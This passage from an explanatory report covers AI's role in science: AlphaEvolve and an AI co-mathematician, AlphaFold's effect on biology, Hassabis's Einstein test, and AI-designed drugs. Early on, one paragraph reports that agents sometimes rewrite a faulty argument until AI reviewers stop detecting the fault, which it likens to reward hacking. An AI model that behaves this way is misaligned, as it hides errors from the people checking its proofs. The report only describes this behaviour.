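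In another project, Gergely Bérczi supplied background notes and a clue from his earlier experiments with AlphaEvolve. The system found that one of his conjectures was false in the two smallest cases and adjusted it before writing a proof. It produced purported proofs of two conjectures, which people were still checking when the paper appeared.

These were successes that the developers chose to present. They acknowledge that other users found the system less effective, but do not count them.

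The developers also tested the system on its own. They removed the opening conversation, set the only goal to "solve the problem" and required a single final answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, then ran this version on the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark. Professors and postdocs write the problems in this tier as short research projects. Epoch entered the problems itself, and the developers did not see them.

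The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48 percent, the highest score of any system Epoch had tested by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, scored 19 percent. Part of the gain may come from extra computing. The co-mathematician had 48 hours per problem and no limit on calls to the model, while Epoch's usual tests limit how much text a model can generate.

This is strong evidence that the agents can solve some hard problems without help. But people had already written precise questions with answers that Epoch could check, so the agents didn't need much of the work that Lackenby and Bérczi did.

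The AI reviewers also have a weakness that resembles reward hacking. When agents cannot fix a faulty argument, they sometimes keep rewriting it until the reviewers no longer detect the fault. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare, but that people can also find such arguments hard to untangle.

### AlphaFold's reach and its effect on research

Google usually describes AlphaFold's success by its reach, which it puts at about three million users. More than 35,000 papers cite it, according to Google DeepMind (2025). These figures show that AlphaFold is very widely used, but not how much it changed what scientists discover. Three studies have tried to measure that, two of them by economists with no stated funding from Google.

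Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found that researchers building on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental protein structures at a 45 to 49 percent higher rate. Their structures were more often unlike known ones but had lower resolution. Google DeepMind commissioned and supported the analysis, which it calls independent. Innovation Growth Lab says its findings "are not conclusive". The main difficulty is that productive laboratories may be quicker to adopt new tools.

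Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, avoid this problem by counting all the structures that biologists deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. The number stayed almost unchanged from July 2021, when AlphaFold's predictions became public, through early 2024. It should have fallen if AlphaFold had replaced experiments. More than 60 percent of the structures near the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

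Biologists had good reasons to keep determining protein structures by experiment. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures, which found that roughly a tenth of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Experiments can also show a protein in a particular situation, such as when it is attached to a drug. But some biologists may simply prefer to keep doing the work they trained for.

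AlphaFold changed how researchers use X-ray crystallography, in which they reconstruct a protein's shape from the pattern that X-rays make when they pass through a crystal of it. This is much easier if researchers can start from a similar known structure, and they can now start from a prediction instead. For proteins with no similar solved structure, use of this shortcut rose by 21 percentage points, from just under half of cases.

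Hill and Stein also measured AlphaFold's effect on other basic research, such as what a protein does or how it contributes to disease. AlphaFold gave biologists much more new information about unsolved proteins, whose structure nobody had measured, than about solved ones. The economists therefore compared how fast research on the two groups grew, using about 547,000 proteins. For example, if annual papers rose from 1,000 to 1,100 on solved proteins and from 100 to 132 on unsolved ones, research would have grown by a factor of 1.10 for the solved group and 1.32 for the unsolved group, a relative increase of 20 percent.

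The actual relative increase was 16 to 25 percent, and 35 to 40 percent by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release, which makes AlphaFold a likely cause. Papers on previously unsolved proteins also cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50 percent more often, although only about 2 percent of all the papers cited them.

Researchers can have a lot of work left after AlphaFold makes a prediction. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had been studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a sperm protein whose role in reproduction nobody knew. Pauli's team then proposed that Tmem81 works together with two other proteins to recognize a protein on the egg, and ran further experiments that supported the idea.

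Hill and Stein found no significant increase in early drug research on proteins with newly predicted structures. They counted published laboratory tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, an early step in finding a drug. The estimate is imprecise and could miss a real effect, because only 1 percent of the proteins had any such tests and drug companies keep many of their results private.

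Hill and Stein doubt that biologists had already solved all the proteins worth targeting. They cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15 percent. They think it more likely that scientists must first learn what the other proteins do in a disease. Their study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For a protein that AlphaFold predicts fully, new structures of all kinds rose by 41 percent, and further structures of proteins that biologists had already solved rose by 64 percent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. Biologists produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, but fewer with a completely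 new fold.

This conflicts with the lab's finding of more novel structures and is hard to reconcile with the flat total in the archive. The 41 percent is relative to proteins without usable predictions, so part of it could come from biologists switching between proteins. But if many had switched, the average confidence score of the proteins they solved should have risen, and Hill and Stein found that it fell by about one point. The total count is more reliable because it depends on fewer assumptions.

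Mohnen and Gans are also concerned about AlphaFold's successors, which will learn from the structures that people measure now. If biologists mostly return to familiar proteins, those systems will have less data about unfamiliar ones.

### Whether people do a smaller share of the work

None of these studies measured how long people spent on a problem before and after they began using the systems. The division of tasks is better documented. The table compares it for AlphaEvolve without its new interface, AlphaEvolve with it, and the AI co-mathematician.

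| Task | AlphaEvolve at first | AlphaEvolve with the new interface | AI co-mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | User | User | User |
| Turn it into something a computer can work on | User | AI drafts, and the user corrects | AI drafts goals, and the user approves them |
| Write the starting code and checks | User | AI drafts, and the user corrects | AI |
| Search for an answer | AI | AI | AI |
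| Look for mistakes | User, beyond the evaluator's own checks | AI checks the setup, and the user checks the results | AI reviews, and the user checks the report |
| Decide what the result means | User | User, with AI summaries | User, with an AI report |

People are almost certainly doing a shrinking share of the work on a given mathematical problem, mainly because AI now writes the code and drafts the proofs. Choosing problems and judging results have shifted to AI much less. The FrontierMath test suggests that AI can do everything between those two steps without people if the question is precise and the answer is easy to check.

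The total amount of human work may not shrink, because researchers try more things when each attempt is easier. Eleven mathematicians started more than 2,300 experiments in three months, and someone had to decide which results deserved attention. AlphaFold completely automated structure prediction for its users, but biologists kept measuring structures at about the same rate and did more research on proteins they had neglected.

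Checking is also proving hard to automate, even in software. Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up code that computes on encrypted data, and within 24 hours it had cut the time for one key operation from 10 milliseconds to 4. A programmer still reviews the best version before adding it to Google's code. In principle, a program could confirm that the new code does exactly what the old code did, but *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes that as an unsolved research problem.

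## Tests of whether AI can pose a new scientific question

Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve or the AI co-mathematician still choose their own problems, as do scientists who use AlphaFold and Co-Scientist. According to Hassabis, current AI could not choose the problems for them. But coming up with something new can mean several things, and a system may be good at one and bad at another.

### Four kinds of achievement

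- Solving a stated problem. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of numbers. ChatGPT supplied the main idea and leading mathematicians verified it, according to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026).
- Proposing a hypothesis within a stated goal. Co-Scientist did this when scientists asked it about the causes of liver scarring and it suggested three targets for drugs.
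- Making a conjecture that experts find important. Bernhard Riemann did this in 1859 with his hypothesis about prime numbers, which mathematicians then spent more than a century and a half trying to prove.
- Choosing a new line of research. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren asked whether a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, when most doctors blamed acid and stress. They were right, and doctors now cure many ulcers with antibiotics.

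The examples of an important conjecture and a new line of research both come from people, because no AI system has produced an equally clear success of either kind.

Other mathematicians can check a proof, and an experiment can test a hypothesis. Claims that AI has proposed an important conjecture or a worthwhile line of research are much harder to settle, because it may take decades to find out whether they are true.

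### Hassabis's three tests

In *Daedalus*, Hassabis and Manyika discussed how to tell whether a system is truly creative. Hassabis suggested training one only on knowledge from before 1910 and seeing if it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he said. He also wants to see AI come up with new physics, or a conjecture that mathematicians agree is very meaningful. And he asked whether a system could invent a game as elegant as Go, rather than only find a great new strategy for playing it, as AlphaGo did. He would want several such examples before he considered a system even a candidate for AGI, and then an exhaustive search for its weaknesses.

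Only the relativity test has a known right answer. The other two depend on the opinions of mathematicians or players, who might need years to form them. But the relativity test is expensive to run, because every ordinary language model's training data includes relativity, so researchers have to train a new model from scratch on text that predates the theory.

Hassabis has changed the test's cutoff date more than once. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set it at 1911, according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026). Mentat's *The Einstein test*, a short item on a news digest site, reports that at Google's developer conference in May he described a version with a cutoff before 1905 that asks for special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time, and said that current systems "clearly can't" do it.

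The model's exact cutoff year makes a big difference. In 1907 Einstein published the argument that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on someone who cannot see outside, and he developed general relativity from it. A model with a cutoff of 1910 or 1911 could have read that argument, so it would not have to think of the starting point, though it would still face the very difficult mathematics that occupied Einstein until 1915. A cutoff before 1907 would better test whether AI can pose the question for itself.

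Elon Musk objected that the Einstein test defines superintelligence because Einstein was so exceptional, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a reposted Greek blog article. Hassabis can answer that his definition of AGI covers everything human minds have done, including Einstein's work. But a system that failed the test might still be as good at choosing questions as most working scientists, since hardly any of them would have found general relativity either.

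### An argument that language models cannot make the leap

Zahavy (2026), a colleague of Hassabis at Google DeepMind, tries to explain in *LLMs can't jump* why AI systems would fail such tests. The paper starts from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist makes an intuitive jump from experience to basic principles, deduces consequences from them, and compares those consequences with experience. Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly learning deduction, but lacks a mechanism for abduction (inventing an explanation).

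The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarizes his distinction between two forms of abduction. In the ordinary form, a reasoner picks the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He accepts that language models can do this. In the harder form, the reasoner invents a cause that nobody has yet put into words.

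Zahavy's main example is general relativity, because Einstein had almost no wrong prediction to correct. Experiments had confirmed Newton's physics very precisely. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had explained by proposing a hidden planet called Vulcan. AI models mostly learn by reducing the gap between their predictions and reality, so Zahavy expects that an AI model would also have kept Newton's theory and added the planet. He thinks Einstein's idea came from imagining the physical experience of a person in free fall, who no longer feels gravity. He concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

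The claim about the missing error is open to question. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity no influence can travel faster than light. A system that compared the two theories could in principle have detected this contradiction without new measurements. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes a cutoff test that would give the system consistency constraints of this kind alongside observations from before relativity.

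According to *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), the limit that Zahavy describes is still debated, now that laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from Co-Scientist's hypotheses. But those confirmations hardly affect his argument, because Co-Scientist's successful fibrosis targets were known proteins with existing drugs against them. Its hypotheses therefore fall within the ordinary form of abduction that he accepts language models can perform.

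### Models trained on old text

Several groups have built the kind of model that Hassabis's test needs. The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), they mention Hassabis's question about general relativity as one that such models could answer, and suggest checking whether a model can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. Their published results are for easier tasks.

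In one experiment, researchers gave the language model talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how improbable the wording was according to the model. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. In another experiment, they tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. Performance improved slowly with model size, but every correct solution was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. The best solution reversed a simple cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, which takes some understanding of inverses but is very far from devising a new theory of gravity.

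Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to exclude later knowledge. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913, after removing library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes. In training it to answer questions, they accepted only answers that used words from the historical source, plus a short list of common function words. They then measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Like other historical models, it rated events after its cutoff as less probable, while a modern model's ratings stayed fairly flat.

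It is still difficult to keep later knowledge out of the training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the larger version contains some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. If a model with a 1910 cutoff did produce general relativity, researchers would first have to rule out a modern preface or footnote in one of its books as the source.

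A failure would currently be even harder to interpret because these models are weak in general. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren, most with four options.

| Model | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
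| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing, and TypewriterLM did only slightly better than that. The historical models trail the modern one partly because some questions cover things nobody knew before 1914, but they also learned from less text, much of it with errors from automatic scanning. The text is also poorly suited to physics. Only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from a collection of scientific papers, although its books include science too. Einstein wrote his early papers on gravity in German, and both TypewriterLM and talkie learned almost entirely from English.

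*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* cites the Machina Mirabilis project as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test, but leaves open whether AI can rediscover theories like Einstein's.

The writer Robin Sloan ran an informal test with the model talkie. He asked it whether electric circuits might correspond to the logic of George Boole, a connection that Claude Shannon found in the 1930s and that became a foundation of digital computing. Talkie's answer began "I think not", even though Sloan's question had already suggested the connection, which was the hard part of Shannon's idea. Sloan points out that the test was unfair, since nobody has yet trained talkie to reason at length before answering.

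Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be much weaker than the systems that solved Erdős problems in 2026. For at least a few years, results on the relativity test will probably reflect the models' limited training data as much as their creativity.

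A medical version of the test might be more practical. A model with a 1980 cutoff could train on a far larger literature, much of it in English, and researchers could then ask it why people get stomach ulcers. Naming ulcers would point the model to the right subject, so researchers would learn more by asking only which accepted beliefs about disease deserved a second look.

### Tests that use today's models

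Disguising a famous discovery does not reliably correct for a model having read about it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test on five episodes, three from history and two that the researchers constructed. In each, a 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein's theory did and Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory did not. The model was right in 87 percent of 60 trials when the researchers named the things involved, and in 48 percent when they replaced the names, which is no better than guessing.

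The researchers conclude that the model was recalling the answers rather than judging them. That fits the average result, but relativity was an exception, because the model chose Einstein's explanation in every trial, even when the names were replaced. It may have recognized the episode despite the new names, or this episode may have been easier to judge. Testing one fairly small model on five episodes isn't enough to tell which.

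Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, proposed in March 2025 that testers choose a discovery too recent for a model to know about and see whether the model asks the right questions. This would avoid using a weak model limited to historical knowledge. The test of Co-Scientist on bacterial genes was similar, except that the researchers supplied the question.

*Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes software that produces scientific questions by looking for contradictions between papers, claims that rest on a single source, and assumptions that nobody has examined. To test it, the researchers gave it only papers from before a certain date, then compared its questions with what scientists in the field worked on over the next five years. They observe that in most earlier systems the human operator chose the question or the prompt implied it.

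This is one of the few direct tests of choosing a line of research, but its scoring favors questions that scientists were about to ask anyway. Marshall and Warren's question about ulcers might have scored badly for several years, because most doctors did not take it seriously. A high score can therefore show that software has good ordinary judgment about what to study next, which would be valuable, but Hassabis is looking for almost the opposite.

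Other researchers would leave more of the inquiry to the system. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose having AI rediscover known breakthroughs. A team of experts would act as its research assistant and supply the results of any experiment that scientists of the period could have run. The system would then have to decide what to measure and what the measurements mean. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws, where the system could not rely on remembered answers. If AI succeeded there and on historical discoveries but still produced no comparable advance in real physics, the theories left to discover might be too complex or impossible to test.

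### The Co-Scientist paper and Hassabis's remark

The current version of the Co-Scientist paper by Gottweis and colleagues lists Hassabis among its 51 authors. According to its summary, the system formulates "demonstrably novel research hypotheses". Taken literally, this contradicts his remark on *60 Minutes* that AI could not yet come up with a new hypothesis.

The two statements are compatible if he meant a more demanding kind of novelty, as his later remarks suggest. His examples in *Daedalus*, the Riemann hypothesis and asking the right question, concern making an important conjecture and choosing a line of research. In New Delhi, while discussing general relativity, he said that current systems do not generate new hypotheses "of this calibre" (HotNews.ro, *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea*, 2026). The claim in the Co-Scientist paper is about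 proposing hypotheses within a stated goal, and according to its summary, the system works from scientists' research objectives and existing evidence.

Gottweis and colleagues rate the bacterial gene test as very open, with a "vast and dynamic" range of unknowns, but the test also began from a precise question. The word "demonstrably" is harder to defend, because a laboratory test can show that a hypothesis is right but not that nobody had thought of it before.

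In May 2026, Hassabis still said that current systems would fail his test. If his October forecast for AGI is right, a system should pass tests like these by about the end of 2029.

### Who asked the question in the discoveries of 2026

IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which AI systems solved nine Erdős problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, without human help. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) covers a result from OpenAI, a competitor, about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long assumed that certain interactions between gluons cancel out in the simplest approximation, but the result showed that they do not under particular conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 conjectured a formula for these interactions, and another OpenAI model proved it.

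| Result | Who posed the question | What AI contributed | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem #1196 | Erdős, and Price decided to try it | The main idea of the proof | Mathematicians |
| Nine Erdős problems | Erdős | Complete proofs | Lean, a program that verifies proofs |
| Gluon formula | Physicists working with OpenAI | The formula and its proof | The physicists, who are co-authors |
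| A theory of quantum gravity | Physicists, over many decades | Extensive help with an 83-page preprint | No confirmation within a week of publication |

Of these results, the gluon formula comes closest to an important conjecture. Anthropic, which has little reason to flatter a rival, calls it genuinely new but says it is unclear how far the method will generalize. The formula also settles only one question in particle physics, so it is much less significant than the Riemann hypothesis.

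The quantum gravity result would matter far more if it held up. On November 25, 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published a preprint that proposes how gravity could work in empty space at the quantum scale, where calculations usually give infinite answers. The proposal reproduces the known formula for the entropy of black holes, and Einstein's equations at low energies. Chandrasekaran used about 400 million tokens of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and OpenAI provided the computing power. According to IO+, the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems that he attributed to the AI, and the mathematical physicist Peter Woit called the preprint a "publicity stunt". Even if the answer is new, the question of how to reconcile gravity with quantum theory is one of the oldest open problems in physics.

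OpenAI's claim in September 2026 to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, is a similar case. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which Hassabis mentioned along with the Riemann hypothesis as examples of conjectures that AI can't yet make. Solving it is an enormous achievement if the proof is right, but people had posed the problem and agreed that it mattered long before. In a Greek magazine article quoted by NewsNowGR, Giorgos Evangelopoulos compares such systems to someone who finds a needle after others have built the barn and shown where to look.

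Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that human researchers no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge or creativity behind a discovery. He thinks people still pose the question, since their remaining tasks are to define the objective, prompt the system and supervise it.

The AI Scientist comes closer to choosing its own research, because it generates ideas for machine learning studies as well as carrying them out. IO+ reports that in an independent evaluation, 42 percent of its experiments failed because of coding errors. One AI-written manuscript nevertheless scored above the average acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The reviewers evidently found it competent, but most competent workshop papers do not start a new line of research.

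## Drugs designed with AI: what has reached patients

A clinical trial can show within a few years whether a drug works, so the drugs that AI has already helped design are an early check on Hassabis's forecast about disease. His company, Isomorphic Labs, had not announced a first trial patient by late November 2026. Other companies are further along, and the best-known result is for rentosertib, a lung disease drug.

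### Isomorphic Labs since 2021

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold's success. The company signed its first large agreements, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024, according to CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit*. The drug companies agreed to pay $82.5 million upfront and up to about $2.9 billion more if the work reached milestones, so less than 3 percent of the possible total was guaranteed. Such agreements are normal in the industry because they let a drug company try a new method without risking much money. Isomorphic announced an expansion of the Novartis agreement in February 2025 and a collaboration with Johnson & Johnson in January 2026.

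On November 19, 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced an agreement with Merck & Co. (MSD outside the United States and Canada). Isomorphic will design small molecules against one cancer target. Merck will supply some of its data, run the preclinical tests and clinical trials, and make and sell any drug that results.

Investors have taken a much larger risk than the partners. Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Jensen's *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026) reports that the two rounds in 2026 were the largest in biotechnology that year. The latest reportedly valued the company at $50 billion, a figure Isomorphic would not confirm. A skeptical Hindustan Times column noted that this is more than the value of Biogen, Alnylam or BioNTech, all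 of which already sell medicines. The valuation reflects investors' expectations and is very weak evidence that the drugs work.

### The first trial keeps moving

Hassabis originally hoped to have an AI-designed drug in trials by the end of 2025. That July, Fortune (2025) reported that Isomorphic Labs was "gearing up" for its first human trials. Its president, Max Jaderberg, used the same words at a conference in April 2026. By then the expected start had moved to the end of 2026, according to the news aggregator AgentScout (2026). In October, CzechCrunch still expected trials to begin that year. On November 23, Isomorphic's website described its lead programs as "now advancing towards the clinic", without naming a drug or a date.

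The date has therefore slipped by at least a year. Such delays are common, since a company can discover late that a molecule is toxic or difficult to manufacture. Despite the delay, Isomorphic Labs (2026) quoted Jaderberg in its May 2026 funding announcement as saying that "our drug design engine works" and had identified viable candidates faster than ever before.

If the first trial starts around the end of 2026, Isomorphic will have taken about five years to reach it, almost the same as the median of 5.1 years from first financing to first trial among the nine successful start-ups described earlier. The comparison is a little unfair because Isomorphic spent much of that time building software it can reuse, so its second and third drugs will be a better test of its speed.

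At the 2025 pace of clinical development, a drug that enters trials at the end of 2026 would finish in late 2036, more than a year after the fairest deadline for Hassabis's forecast. Some cancer drugs take much less time. The FDA approved osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, in November 2015, less than three years after its first trial began. Isomorphic Labs says its programs are in cancer and immune diseases, so one could reach patients before 2035 if it works unusually well.

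### From a list of requirements to a molecule

Isomorphic's main tool is the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, which the company announced in February 2026. It combines several AI models, some that predict how a molecule will behave and others that propose new molecules.

Isomorphic Labs' *Our Tech* estimates that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. The largest collections that drug companies screen contain about a billion compounds, or one in every 10⁵¹ possible molecules. IsoDDE can consider molecules that nobody has ever made, but it too can examine only a tiny fraction of the total.

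Jaderberg described the process in a report for the company's fifth anniversary. 凤凰网's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻* (2026), a very enthusiastic article on a Chinese news site, summarizes his main example, an unnamed protein called Target D. The work went roughly as follows:

1. A drug designer wrote a specification. It named the target and the effect that the drug should have on it. It also set how selective the molecule had to be (how far it must leave other proteins alone), how well it should dissolve, and how easily it should pass into cells.
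2. AI agents proposed molecules and predicted how well each one met the specification.
3. The agents tried very varied chemical structures at first, then concentrated on the most promising ones. The search took two to four days.
4. Scientists chose which molecules to make and tested them in the laboratory.

The specification does the same job as AlphaEvolve's evaluator, but it has several goals that often conflict. A change that makes a molecule bind more tightly may also make it dissolve less well. The agents therefore look for molecules on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other candidate is at least as good on every property and better on at least one.

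Suppose molecule A scores 9 for potency and 3 for solubility, B scores 6 and 7, and C scores 5 and 5. C drops out because B beats it on both. A and B are both on the frontier, and choosing between them depends on how much each property matters. If the two count equally, B wins by 13 to 12. If potency counts double, A wins by 21 to 19. Software can add the scores, but somebody who knows the disease has to set the weights. A pill that patients take every day for years needs a different balance from a drug they receive in a hospital for a week.

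According to 凤凰网, the molecules for Target D did extremely well compared with reference molecules that human experts had taken three to five years to develop. Isomorphic chose the example, and other scientists can't repeat the comparison because the company has not identified the target. The reference molecules came from published papers, so chemists had already worked on this target. The example is therefore evidence that AI can design a molecule faster against a protein that people have already chosen, but not that acting on that protein helps patients.

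Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials fit a lock that turns out to be the wrong one, Hindustan Times explained. The investor Bruce Booth counts more than 100 drug programs against each of the world's eight most popular targets, and expects AI to make the crowding worse. This is quite likely if better design software mainly makes it cheaper to develop more drugs for familiar targets.

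Isomorphic Labs seems to agree that design is not enough, since it plans to spend part of its $5 billion on working with partners to understand how diseases work, and part on its own ability to run trials. The company also says it has found new biological mechanisms and previously unknown pockets in proteins, and that laboratory tests confirmed them. If it publishes those results, they will be more relevant to curing disease than the speed of its searches.

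### Accuracy claims that outsiders can't check

Isomorphic Labs (2026) compared IsoDDE with AlphaFold 3 and other methods on several tasks. All the results come from the company's own report.

The first task is to predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. The hardest test cases are those least like the models' training data. IsoDDE was right about 50 percent of the time on these and AlphaFold 3 about 23 percent, according to the blogger Dubach. This big improvement matters because new drugs often involve unfamiliar chemistry.

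The second is binding affinity, or how tightly a molecule holds its target. Chemists have usually had to choose between fast, rough predictions and slow simulations of the physics. Isomorphic says IsoDDE is faster and more accurate than the simulations, which also need a measured structure to start from. Dubach gives its correlation with measured values as 0.85, against 0.78 for a leading physics-based method. Squaring these figures shows that IsoDDE accounts for about 72 percent of the variation between molecules and the physics-based method about 61 percent. The gain in accuracy is useful but modest, and chemists would probably benefit more from the speed.

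For antibodies, Isomorphic reports that IsoDDE produced high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an openly available model. A ratio that large usually means the weaker system almost never succeeded. If Boltz-2 succeeded 1 percent of the time, for example, IsoDDE would have succeeded about 20 percent.

The most striking example is cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For 15 years, researchers thought drugs could attach to it in one main place, until a laboratory study found a second, hidden pocket. IsoDDE located both pockets from cereblon's amino acid sequence alone. But the company ran this test after the discovery and could choose which example to show. For the evidence to be as convincing as AlphaFold's CASP results, IsoDDE would have to find pockets before anyone had measured them, and the company would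 have to report its misses too.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, told Scientific American that he was especially impressed by the predictions for molecules very different from the training data, which he took as a sign that Isomorphic had done "something pretty novel". He was relying on the company's report, because Isomorphic does not plan to reveal its method. Clinical Laboratory International notes that the public can't use IsoDDE and that the report has little detail about its design or training, which developers of open models have criticized.

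DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's method and code. Isomorphic has good commercial reasons to keep its drug design tool, IsoDDE, secret, but for now outsiders have only the company's claims about its accuracy. If the tool is as good as Isomorphic says, the best public evidence will be drugs that pass their trials.

### Rentosertib and the drugs that are further along

Insilico Medicine has the most advanced portfolio of AI-designed drugs in trials, according to Dubach. Its drug rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which the lungs gradually scar for no known reason. Most patients die within a few years of diagnosis.

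Insilico used AI in two steps. One program analyzed biological data and ranked possible targets, from which the company picked TNIK, a protein that no approved drug acts on. A second program then proposed molecules to block it. Insilico says that its chemists made and tested fewer than 80 molecules and had a candidate about 18 months after identifying the target. Discovery usually takes three to six years. People ran the laboratory tests, the animal studies and the trials.

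In June 2025, Nature Medicine published the results of a small early Phase 2 (Phase 2a) trial of rentosertib. Researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to take one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The researchers mainly checked safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath.

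| | Highest dose (60 mg once a day) | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18 | 17 |
| At least one adverse event | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average change in lung capacity | +98.4 mL | −20.3 mL |
| Plausible range for that change (95% confidence interval) | +10.9 to +185.9 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

The gap of nearly 119 milliliters is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally lose lung capacity. But the two ranges overlap, and a rough calculation from them suggests the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 250 milliliters. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhea.

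Pamrevlumab, another drug for the same disease, shows why a larger trial is necessary. It slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial with 103 patients, then failed in Phase 3 in 2023. Rentosertib's evidence is weaker than pamrevlumab's was at the same stage. Even so, rentosertib is probably the best single piece of evidence that AI can help find drug targets as well as design drugs, since Insilico used AI to find a target that other companies had mostly ignored.

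BenevolentAI, a British company, used its AI software to choose the targets for an eczema drug called BEN-2293. In April 2023 the company announced that the drug was safe in a Phase 2a trial but had not reduced itching or inflammation significantly more than a placebo.

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that its developers don't usually call AI-designed. Nimbus Therapeutics developed it using Schrödinger's software, which combines machine learning with simulations of the physics of how molecules interact. The Japanese company Takeda bought the drug and in November 2026 was waiting for the FDA's decision, Hindustan Times reported. Schrödinger's chief executive, Ramy Farid, said that people hadn't heard about the pill "because we weren't calling it AI". The pill's target, TYK2, was already well known, and in 2022 the FDA had approved another psoriasis drug that acts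 on it.

BigHat Biosciences has given the first patient BHB810, an antibody it engineered with AI to treat stomach and other digestive cancers. The antibody carries a cancer-killing drug to tumor cells and, according to the company, eliminated or nearly eliminated tumors across almost 30 laboratory models of cancer. As with zasocitinib, scientists already knew the target, and BigHat used AI to make a better molecule for it.

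### How often AI-discovered drugs succeed

The most widely cited analysis of these drugs' progress is a 2024 paper in Drug Discovery Today by Madura Jayatunga of Boston Consulting Group and colleagues. They counted how many drugs from companies that specialize in AI had completed each phase of clinical trials by the end of 2023.

| | Completed | Succeeded | Success rate | Plausible range (95% confidence interval) |
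|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 88% | 68–97% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12–74% |

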